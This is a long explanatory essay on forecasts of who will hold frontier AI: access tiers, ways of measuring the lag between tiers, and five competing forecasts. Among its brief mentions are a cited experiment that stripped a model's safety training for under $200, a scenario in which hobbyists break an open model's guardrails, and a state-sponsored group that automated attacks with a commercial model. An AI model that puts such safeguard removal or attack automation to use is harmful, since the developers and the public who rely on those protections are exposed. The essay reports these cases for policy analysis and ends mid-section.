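# Who will have the most capable AI: forecasts for the public, institutions and governments

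## The tiers of access and how the gap between them is measured

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence are about when a system will reach some level of ability, such as writing most software or doing the work of a research scientist. Others are about who will be able to use such a system once it exists. In the first years of commercial chatbots, these two questions were nearly the same, because developers usually put their newest model on general sale. By 2026 they had become separate questions, because developers were releasing some models only to selected organisations and keeping others in house. People disagree about where this will lead partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because "access", "capability" and "behind" each have several meanings.

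### Three tiers, and the people outside them

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at a given time. Access to AI falls into three tiers, depending on the terms. The public tier covers what anyone can use: consumer products, access that developers sell to any customer, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The institutional tier covers what companies, universities and other organisations get through contracts or vetting that ordinary users cannot obtain. The high-authority tier covers what government bodies, especially security agencies, can use or command.

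A user's tier depends on the terms of access, not on who the user is. A bank that pays the list price for a generally available model is in the public tier, and so is a civil servant with an ordinary chatbot subscription. The definitions also don't guarantee that any tier is ahead of another. A security agency could easily get a given model later than a software company does.

The people who build the models fit none of these tiers. An engineer at a frontier developer can use a new model before customers see it, or even if they never will. Such use, called internal deployment, needs no sales contract, outside vetting or public authority. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 going through internal data at the developer Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any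 the public has seen. Staff may also run their models far more heavily than outsiders do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put the companies' computing power for this at "like 10,000x" that of ordinary users, which is best read as a loose order of magnitude.

The staff are several groups, since each company's employees get early use of only that company's models. They are also the hardest users to study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

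### Five senses of having a capability

Saying that a group "has" an AI capability can mean at least five things, and people arguing about access often shift from one meaning to another.

In the weakest sense, humanity has a capability as soon as a model with that capability exists. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician with a publication date of 8 May 2026 and the status "Unreleased". The company had the capability, while the public could read about it but not use it.

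Under vetted access, a developer releases a model, or a version with fewer restrictions, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and two months later only selected institutions and companies could use it (Tanabe, 2026, *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*).

People with access to a model can't necessarily use all of its capabilities. A hosted model refuses some requests, and its developer can watch for abuse and cut users off. Users who download a model, however, may be able to remove its restrictions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

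Cost also limits access, because hard tasks can require a lot of inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median figure comes to $600,000 a year. An outsider with permission to use the same model might be unable to afford a week of such use.

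Finally, users who have the model, the permission and the budget may still fail to get results. Even inside OpenAI, agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such internal data as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in messy real work. Researchers have only begun to measure directly how well users turn access into results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same piece of training code run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. This design can show how much a better model improves a user's results, which testing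 the model alone cannot.

So "the public now has expert-level AI" could be true if it means that people are allowed to use such AI, but false if it means that they have the budget to use it. Most published measurements of the gap between tiers cover only which models exist and who may use them.

### Computing a lag

The usual measure of the gap between tiers is the capability lag, the time from when any model first reaches a given score to when a model in a lower tier first matches it.

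1. Choose a test and a score on it.
2. Find the first model of any kind to reach that score, and note its release date.
3. Find the first model in the lower tier to reach the same score, and note its release date.
4. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of open-weight models, reports a lag of 4.3 months in one case. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first model to cross a certain threshold, and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open-weight model to cross it.

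The 4.3-month lag could be dated to September 2024, when the wait began, or to January 2025, when it ended. The choice affects whether the gap appears to be widening. If each lag is dated to its start, the latest entries can include only quick catch-ups, because the slow ones are still running, and the gap will seem to shrink. Dating each lag to its end avoids this problem. Luck can also bias the measurement. The first model to pass a threshold has often scored well partly by chance, and if testers try more closed models than open ones, closed models will benefit from this more often, making the measured lag too long.

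Epoch AI averages the lag between open-weight and frontier models over many days, because a single threshold is weak evidence for a general claim. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the number of days since that date. To test for significance, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the resampled fits. The average lag under this rule was four months. It would have been six if Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly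 higher, so two analysts who quote different lags may be using different matching rules rather than disagreeing about the models.

The same procedure works for any two groups. Epoch AI has also applied it to countries, and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The date in step two is more important for questions of access, because it is a release date. If a company finishes a model in March and sells it in September, the lag is counted from September, and if the company never releases the model, it isn't counted at all. A published lag therefore measures how far the lower tier is behind the best model with public scores, but puts no upper limit on how far that tier is behind the best model in existence. Epoch acknowledges this, and adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private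 benchmarks than on public ones. Unreleased models and this difference in scores would both make the measured lag too short.

### Months, points and ratios

A lag in months measures how long the lower tier must wait to match the higher tier's current AI, but not how much less capable its AI is in the meantime. Measuring that requires comparing the two tiers on the same day, as a difference in index points or as a ratio.

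In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 ECI points, which Epoch AI compared to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but the number of points between them is poor evidence of how much better.

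Epoch's own numbers support Lewis's point. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of around 7 points as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 table, the two models score 147.3 and 150.0, less than three points apart. The models had not changed, so presumably the scale changed when Epoch refitted the index to a larger body of scores. Comparing point gaps from different years is therefore risky unless both come from the same version of the index.

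Ratios need a scale with a natural unit, and the best-known one is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's time, and the model usually works much faster. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do any two-hour job.

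This scale shows the difference in capability between the tiers, which a lag in months leaves out. As an illustration, suppose the lower tier stays exactly four months behind and the frontier horizon doubles every *D* months. The frontier model can then handle tasks 2^(4/*D*) times as long as the lower tier's best model can. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days (4.3 months) for the period since 2023. For the period since 2024, it estimated 109 days (3.6 months) on its older set of tasks and 89 days on a newer, larger set. The table uses the 109-day estimate.

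| Frontier horizon doubles every | Frontier tasks are longer by a factor of | Lower tier's horizon when the frontier reaches 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | 1.9 | 13 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 | 11 hours |

The lag is four months in every row while the ratio rises, so a constant lag can hide a growing gap. In this example, the lower tier would have to cut its lag to about two months to hold the ratio at 1.5. Measured in hours, the gap grows even when the pace is steady. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a frontier of 24 hours is 13 hours ahead of the lower tier. After another 7.2 months, the frontier is at 96 hours and the lead is 52 hours.

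ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-estimated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would put the ratio between 2.0 and 2.4. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

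The ratio between two task lengths also doesn't measure how much harder one task is than the other. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so ratios are a fairer guide for tasks that take hours, the lengths frontier models have now reached.

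### Forecasts, scenarios and proposals

Writing about future access comes in three kinds, which need different tests. A forecast names an event, a date and a probability. An invented example is "There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 an open-weight model will score within three months of the best model on sale." Anyone can check a forecast when its date arrives, and a forecaster who makes many of them builds up a track record.

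A scenario is a coherent story without a probability. Tanabe, writing for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, builds three scenarios based on how soon models on a par with the frontier spread widely and how strictly developers and governments control access. In the first, controlled access expands and works. In the second, governance fragments and leaves an unstable split between restricted and general models. In the third, governance erodes and the strongest AI becomes available to practically everyone. Tanabe placed the world of June 2026 in the first scenario and warned that a move to the third would leave little time to prepare for misuse. These scenarios are useful to a company drawing up plans, but they can't turn out wrong until someone attaches dates and probabilities to them.

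The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), which Toh and Jain proposed in the autumn of 2026, sets out how access ought to be arranged. It separates the question of how capable a system may become from the question of who may have it, and answers the second by sorting systems into three tiers by purpose. "AI for Learning" would be deliberately limited in capability, and anyone could use it anonymously and download the weights. "AI for Exploration" would serve research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" would go only to vetted organisations, with every use logged, access revocable and no downloadable weights.

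These tiers group systems, unlike the public, institutional and high-authority tiers, which are based on users. MAIAM has no separate category for governments, and it offers little coverage of the developer's own staff because it concerns who "downstream" of the developer may have a capability.

MAIAM gives a system a provisional tier for each of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest of the four becomes the final tier. A tutoring program that could act for long periods without supervision would therefore be placed in the frontier tier, regardless of its label. Toh and Jain would prefer that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers instead of developers.

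Toh and Jain also express the idea mathematically. The breadth of access runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone) and must stay under a ceiling, which falls as capability, autonomy or stakes rise, and rises with demonstrated safety. They call this "the model's prediction in one line", but it is a rule about how much access is permissible, not a forecast of how much there will be. If every developer published its strongest weights tomorrow, that would violate the rule but not refute it.

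The proposal relies on predictions that institutions will be able to run the scheme and that tests will be good enough to place systems correctly. Toh and Jain concede that the science behind such tests is young, that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that weights leak. They expect some developers in some countries to publish frontier models anyway, so the scheme would make the spread of these models rarer and more expensive but would not end it.

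## Five forecasts of who will hold the most capable AI

Toh and Jain describe how access ought to work. Writers who forecast how it will work fall into five groups. The first expects capability to spread to nearly everyone after a short delay. The second expects companies and governments to ration it in stages. The third thinks developers will keep the decisive systems for their own use, and the fourth thinks the state will take command of them. The fifth thinks access matters much less than people's ability to use the AI they have.

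Few of these writers give dates, and none gives a probability for their predictions about access, so most of their work falls somewhere between a forecast and a scenario. Their answers also overlap. A new model could stay with its developer for months, then go to a security agency, then to a list of approved companies and finally to the public, and a different answer would seem correct at each stage.

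### Capability spreads to nearly everyone

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), by three researchers at MIT, makes the most detailed case for wide diffusion. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold every year, with a "meek" one whose budget never changes. Both benefit as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. The leader pulls ahead at first because it also spends more, but each doubling of computing power improves a model less than the last. Eventually the leader has little left to gain, at least at predicting human text, while the meek developer still gains a lot from cheaper chips and better methods. The gap in performance therefore grows, peaks and shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing.

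Most people want to run a good model rather than train one, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to close sooner for them. The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen very fast, and once a user's fixed budget covers the best model, that user has caught up completely.

The timing depends on which modest model is compared with the frontier. For models with about seven billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a good home computer, the frontier's advantage would be greatest around 2027. The forecast gives no date by which the gap becomes negligible, so for five or ten years out it predicts that the gap will shrink but not by how much. Eventually, access to powerful models would be about as common as owning a computer.

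Until then, there may be what Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window", a period when large organisations have much better models than everyone else. Trusted organisations could learn how to handle dangerous abilities before they become common, but small groups could also use the window to accumulate power. Once it closes, limits on computing power would no longer keep such abilities scarce. Governments would have to monitor AI far more closely or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs.

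This forecast depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that better algorithms reach the meek developer as well as the leader, which requires the leading companies' methods to leak, be published or be easy to rediscover. The second is that models are learning something fixed, roughly the body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure what happens when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and developers now rely heavily on both.

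Advocates of open-weight models make a similar forecast on commercial grounds. In July 2024, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that AI would develop like operating systems, where free Linux overtook closed rivals. He predicted that Meta's Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Llama did not take the lead that year, but the argument requires only that any one developer near the frontier gain more from having everyone build on its model than from selling access.

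Such a developer might still try, and fail, to restrict what people do with the model. This happens in one scenario from *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios written in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. A fictional company makes a breakthrough in 2027, and rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later an open-weight developer matches it. That developer is worried about misuse, so it builds in guardrails against malicious retraining and withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Hobbyists quickly write their own version of the software. By December a research collective has broken the guardrails without making the model any worse, and the public has an unrestricted frontier-class agent that nobody in the story intended it to have.

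### Companies and governments ration access in stages

In *Cut Off* (May 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks three pressures will make access to frontier models scarce and selective. He disputes the belief that AI will soon be abundant and that the advantage will go to whoever uses it best.

The most visible pressure is security. When a new model could help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, its developer has a good reason to give it to defenders first. Governments then find it appealing to require this. For example, an intelligence agency that keeps software flaws secret would like to know which of them the new model can find, so that it can exploit them before everyone installs a fix.

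Security concerns also include theft and copying. Leicht estimates that "fast followers" such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek are six to nine months behind the frontier. He attributes part of their success to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can't easily earn back their research costs in six months, so he expects them to check identities more strictly and narrow default access even if governments do nothing.

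The second pressure is scarce computing power. A software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost, so it usually wants every market it can get. But serving a frontier model ties up chips, and the leading developers keep running short of them. Leicht thinks falling prices don't solve this because they apply to older capabilities. Next year a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview may be very cheap, but Mythos's successor will probably cost more to use than Mythos did. Countries and firms buying access would have less bargaining power than a software customer, and American firms might be offered access first.

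The third is government leverage. Once officials in Washington have a formal say over who gets a model, they may use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. Leicht points to the Trump administration's habit of bundling issues, where a threat to withhold intelligence can break a deadlock over trade. An ally that had met every security condition could still lose access because of an unrelated dispute.

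The pressures strengthen one another. A developer that is short of chips, for instance, gives up little revenue by turning away a customer it doesn't trust. Together they lead Leicht to expect new models to move through the following stages:

1. The US national security apparatus gets the model. It may delay the release, repair its own defences or use the model against adversaries.
2. The developer gives it to trusted defenders, mainly American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones. They might fix cybersecurity problems quickly, but biological risks or risks from autonomous agents could take some weeks more.
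3. Firms that pass demanding identity checks and satisfy US security concerns get unrestricted access.
4. Everyone else gets the model through limited products, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or the services of a few well-connected start-ups.
5. Unrestricted access for all comes only when the next generation has already entered the same pipeline.

Leicht expects the fourth stage to begin "a few months after development". He gives no calendar dates and no specific forecast for five or ten years from now, but he does say that every chip installed this year makes wider access in three years more likely.

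In his forecast, as in the previous one, the public waits only months, but the two differ in how people can use the model once they get it. Most people in *Cut Off* would be allowed to use the model but couldn't afford to use it heavily, and could use it only for purposes that approved vendors had planned for. A lag computed from release dates would miss nearly all of these limits.

Leicht dislikes the future he predicts and proposes ways to avoid it, which could also make his forecast wrong. The pressures would ease if the world became harder to attack, if developers found technical fixes for distillation, or if construction of data centres caught up with demand. Allied countries could also trade cheap energy for contractual guarantees of access, and cut the power to the data centres if the guarantees were broken.

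### Developers keep the decisive systems for themselves

Under rationing, developers want to sell their best models but run into obstacles. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why developers might stop wanting to sell them.

Researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour in an AI company. A model that can do their work is worth more to its developer than to almost any customer, because it speeds up the creation of the next model. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, when income from selling access could look trivial. Selling such a model would also give competitors access to it, which they could use to catch up. And if the first company to reach some decisive level of capability takes most of the market, even revealing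 how good the model is works against the developer, because the news would spur rivals on.

They therefore think that companies will keep a growing number of systems in house, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. They give no dates of their own and rely on developers' predictions, most of which put human-level AI before or around 2030. They admit that there is little public evidence about internal use. One of their few examples is GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it. Another is Safe Superintelligence, a company that says a safe superintelligence will be its only product, so it would presumably not release anything it builds before then.

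The staff of these companies may get different models from the public, as well as getting them earlier. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often reduce a model's abilities, so a company has a reason to leave them out of the models it uses internally.

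The most detailed forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The story specifies who can use which AI systems in nearly every month of 2027, although people usually read it for its prediction of superhuman AI.

| 2027 | Inside OpenBrain | Governments | The public |
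|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, which triples the speed of algorithmic research | A few dozen US officials know what it can do | Agent-1 and a cheaper version, both released in 2026 |
| February | Agent-2 | US security officials get a presentation; China steals the model | No change |
| March to May | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | The president and his advisers see an early version; allies know nothing | No change |
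| July | Agent-3 | No change | Agent-3-mini, weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper |
| August | Agent-3 | Close allies get limited access to Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini |
| September | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | No change | Agent-3-mini |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cites danger when it withholds Agent-2, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but it learns nothing because only deployment to outsiders counts under the agreement. A hostile government gets Agent-2 months before friendly ones get anything. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini only after its American rivals have released models nearly as good as the one it had in January. Competition ends the withholding, so the length of the wait depends on how far behind the competitors are.

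Agent-3 exists in March, and the public has a weaker, related model by July. By June, OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. At that rate, a four-month delay amounts to more than three years of ordinary progress. This is an extreme case of the problem with measuring lags in months, and it is the main reason people who expect AI to automate AI research worry about delays that others find harmless.

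The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its timelines. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's central estimate moved from 2028 to around 2030 during 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he then moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

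At that pace, counted from publication in April 2025, Agent-2 would be withheld between March and October 2027 and Agent-3-mini would be released between October 2027 and mid-2028. These dates are only a rescaling, and the team has not issued a new forecast of who will have access. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team's later dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out any slowdown that governments might impose.

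One revision bears directly on access. At the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are one month behind OpenBrain. If competition forces releases, a race that close should shorten the public's wait for the best models, unless all three companies decide those models are worth more to them when used internally.

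Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it had predicted "something like the fight over Fable", the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. The resemblance is fairly loose, because in the scenario a company chooses to hold a model back, whereas in June the US government made Anthropic stop selling its model.

### The state takes command

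The best-known version of this forecast is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some kind of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at such work, by about the end of the decade.

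He argued that if superintelligence would let one country overwhelm another's defences, no government that understood this would leave it to a start-up. In his view, a private company can't protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service and has no chain of command fit for a decisive weapon. He expected officials to ignore this while the technology seemed speculative, then move quickly once it no longer did. He thought the result would look more like defence contracting than outright nationalisation, with the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government in a joint venture that in practice worked for the national security state. For other countries he imagined something like Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He set no date for ordinary people to get the best systems, and his deadline for the government project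 has not yet passed.

In 2026, a reader made a more political version of the argument in a comment on *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project had just announced. Like *AI 2027*, it came from that group, and it sets out a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The commenter objected that the plan leaves out the possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies. Because these companies are unpopular, the commenter argued, presidential candidates would compete to offer the toughest response, and a takeover is the simplest one. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, already allows much of this. The commenter added that politicians who believe in superintelligence won't leave it in private hands, while those who don't believe in it have no reason to make a deal with China.

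A state can control a model without owning it, though. It can insist on seeing the model first, decide who may buy it, direct how it is used, or run its development. That a government does one of these is weak evidence that it will do the next. The events of 2026 mostly concern the first two. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that June's executive order on AI, though officially voluntary, had created a licensing regime in practice. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

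In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), written for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Louise Marie Hurel describes the same turn as "securitisation", the scholarly term for recasting an issue as a threat so grave that a small circle may settle it outside ordinary politics. She thinks this is happening to the question of who may use frontier models, and observes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Because the industry has no shared standard that a single company could use to resist pressure, she fears that governments will shape what the companies offer by dealing with each one separately, though she doesn't predict that the state will take them over. A developer that hopes for defence contracts also has its own reasons to cooperate.

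She also describes a reaction that could undo the state's control. Countries that can lose access overnight will try to build their own models or will adopt open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If so, tighter US government control over American models would increase demand for models outside its control. RUSI's article gives no dates for any of this.

### Access matters less than the ability to use it

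Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the assumption made by all the writers so far that having the best model is a large advantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, the adoption of those products by individuals, and their diffusion through the economy as organisations change to use them. Invention can be very fast while the later stages stay slow.

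They like to compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change economies too, and longer where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. An organisation has to find out where a model fails, redesign jobs, settle who is liable and satisfy regulators. Much of the knowledge it needs is unwritten, and some can be learned only by trying things in the real world and waiting for the results.

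On this view, a four-month lag in access hardly matters for most users, because they will need years to absorb what they already have. Two hospitals that buy the same model on the same day could get very different results. The forecast gives no separate expectations for two, five and ten years, though "decades" implies that institutions would still be partway through absorbing AI in 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful models to a few holders for safety. They think such a policy is hard to enforce, concentrates power and leaves society dependent on a few points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to misuse.

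This forecast is about what happens after models improve, so fast progress in the models doesn't count against it. A stronger objection is that a good enough model might itself do the work needed to adopt it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, an AI agent might learn a company's systems and write the missing software, or take over a remote worker's job as it stands. Something like this happens in *AI 2027*, where hiring of new programmers nearly stops within weeks of Agent-3-mini's release.

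The two camps have narrowed their disagreement. In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant. That November, they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI, if deployed within several years, would not be normal. They also agreed that a secret, self-accelerating burst of AI research inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one. The two camps therefore disagree less about what strong AGI would do than about whether it is coming soon.

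Security specialists stress skill for separate reasons. RUSI's Hurel argues that the fixation on closed frontier models distracts from tooling and operators' skill. She cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model and wrote its own scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model plan and use tools. A skilled user of a public model could therefore do more than an ordinary user of a better one. But the group did not need decades to adapt, which suggests that slow diffusion may describe hospitals and ministries better than it does attackers.

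### Scenario sets that vary how centralised AI is

Planners who don't want to rely on one forecast often lay out several on a grid. Tanabe's three scenarios for the Daiwa Institute, published on 4 June 2026, come from such a grid. One axis is how widely frontier-level models spread, and the other is how strictly access to them is governed.

Some of the five forecasts fit this grid well. Leicht's pipeline is a version of expanding controlled access, which Tanabe thought was the situation at the time. The spread of open-weight models would bring the erosion of governance, and Tanabe advises companies to plan for that outcome as if some damage will occur. Hurel's account of inconsistent rules is close to fragmentation.

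The grid can't represent other forecasts. It sorts ways of providing models to users, so it can't show a model that its developer never provides to anyone. It also doesn't distinguish control by developers from control by the state. Eight days after Tanabe's paper appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. The grid would show this only as stricter governance, even though the government had taken over the decision from the company.

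Other sets of scenarios vary how centralised AI is, but in most of them this means how centralised its development is. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (July 2025), by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes eight scenarios that differ in how centralised the development and ownership of AGI are, and how each would affect the balance of power between countries. The CFG scenarios vary the speed of progress and whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

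A scenario's position on the centralisation axis doesn't show how much access the public has to AI. In the CFG scenario called "Big AI", a few companies control the technology, but their products become part of almost everyone's daily life. Conversely, if ten rival companies each kept their best model to themselves, development would be spread out but the public would have access to none of those models.

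Scenario sets also leave futures out on purpose, which makes them poor guides to probability. CFG began with nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors and whether anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 operations, roughly 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The conditions allow 512 combinations, and CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. To keep the set short, it cut futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less useful for policymakers, who need to prepare for trouble. Someone who counted the remaining scenarios would wrongly conclude that widely available frontier AI always leads to large-scale misuse.

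The official scenario sets published in 2026 are less useful for forecasting who will have access. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offers four scenarios for how AI innovation might advance or slow down. *AI 2030 Scenarios*, from the British government's foresight team at GO-Science, offers five, with names that run from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off" and include "Open Frontier". The pace of progress affects who has the best AI, but each of this section's five forecasts could come true at more than one pace.

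### Where the forecasts part

The forecasts differ because they rest on different answers to five questions. The table shows each forecast's answers, and a dash means the forecast doesn't depend on the answer to that question.

| Forecast | Does cheaper computing close the gap? | How long does the public wait? | Do developers hold back? | Can governments control access? | Does equal access give equal results? |
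|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to nearly everyone | Yes, after a peak | Less and less | It would gain them little in the end | Not by limiting computing power alone | – |
| Rationing in stages | No, only for older capabilities | A few months, then limited products | Yes, from users they can't vet or supply | Yes, at least in the US | No, budgets differ |
| Developers keep the best | No, if AI speeds up AI research | Months for weaker versions, perhaps forever for the best | Yes, by choice | Only if companies keep them informed | – |
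| State command | No | No date given | The choice passes to the state | Yes | – |
| Ability over access | It matters less than institutions do | Decades for the full effects | – | Only with difficulty and at high cost | No |

The dispute about cheaper computing is partly about what people need AI for. Gundlach and colleagues could be right about prices, and so could Leicht. A student who needs a tutor can use any model that is good enough, and falling costs will eventually make one affordable. But a bank that needs to find the holes in its software before a thief does must have a model at least as good as the thief's, even if last year's best model is much cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference in performance can decide who wins a contest. The gap could therefore close for most uses and stay open for the ones that governments care about most.

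How long the public waits is the easiest of the five questions to measure, but also the easiest to misread. Everyone who estimates the near-term wait puts it in months, but they disagree about whether the public then gets the same model with the same freedom to use it, and about how much AI progress happens in those months.

Whether developers withhold a model depends on how much it is worth to them for internal use compared with what they could earn by selling it, and on how soon a competitor will sell something similar. Withholding makes more sense as AI gets better at AI research, but less if rivals are close behind and willing to sell, since the company would then give up revenue to protect only a short lead. A company that lacks the chips to serve more customers may also look as if it is withholding its model by choice.

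Governments can control access to the most capable AI while a few companies in one or two countries run the best models in large data centres. They lose that control if comparable weights are free to download, so the state-command and rationing forecasts both depend on open-weight models staying well behind. Control over American companies would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing comparable weights, unless that developer needed to distil American models to stay close to the frontier.

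Leicht agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people with the same model will get unequal results, but for a different reason. He expects this because some people can afford to run the model far more than others, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because organisations differ in how well they can change. More data centres would help with the first problem but do little for the second, which calls for training, reorganisation and time. If capable agents can do the reorganising themselves, however, money can buy that skill too, and the inequality of results again depends on who has access to the best agents.

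## Does cheaper computing close the gap?

Training a program to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to chips that do more work per dollar and algorithms that need less work for the same result. Cheaper training lets more people build a model of a given quality, and it lets the richest developers build a better one. Whether the gap between them narrows depends on how fast each side improves and on how one measures the gap.

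### The biggest spender gets there first

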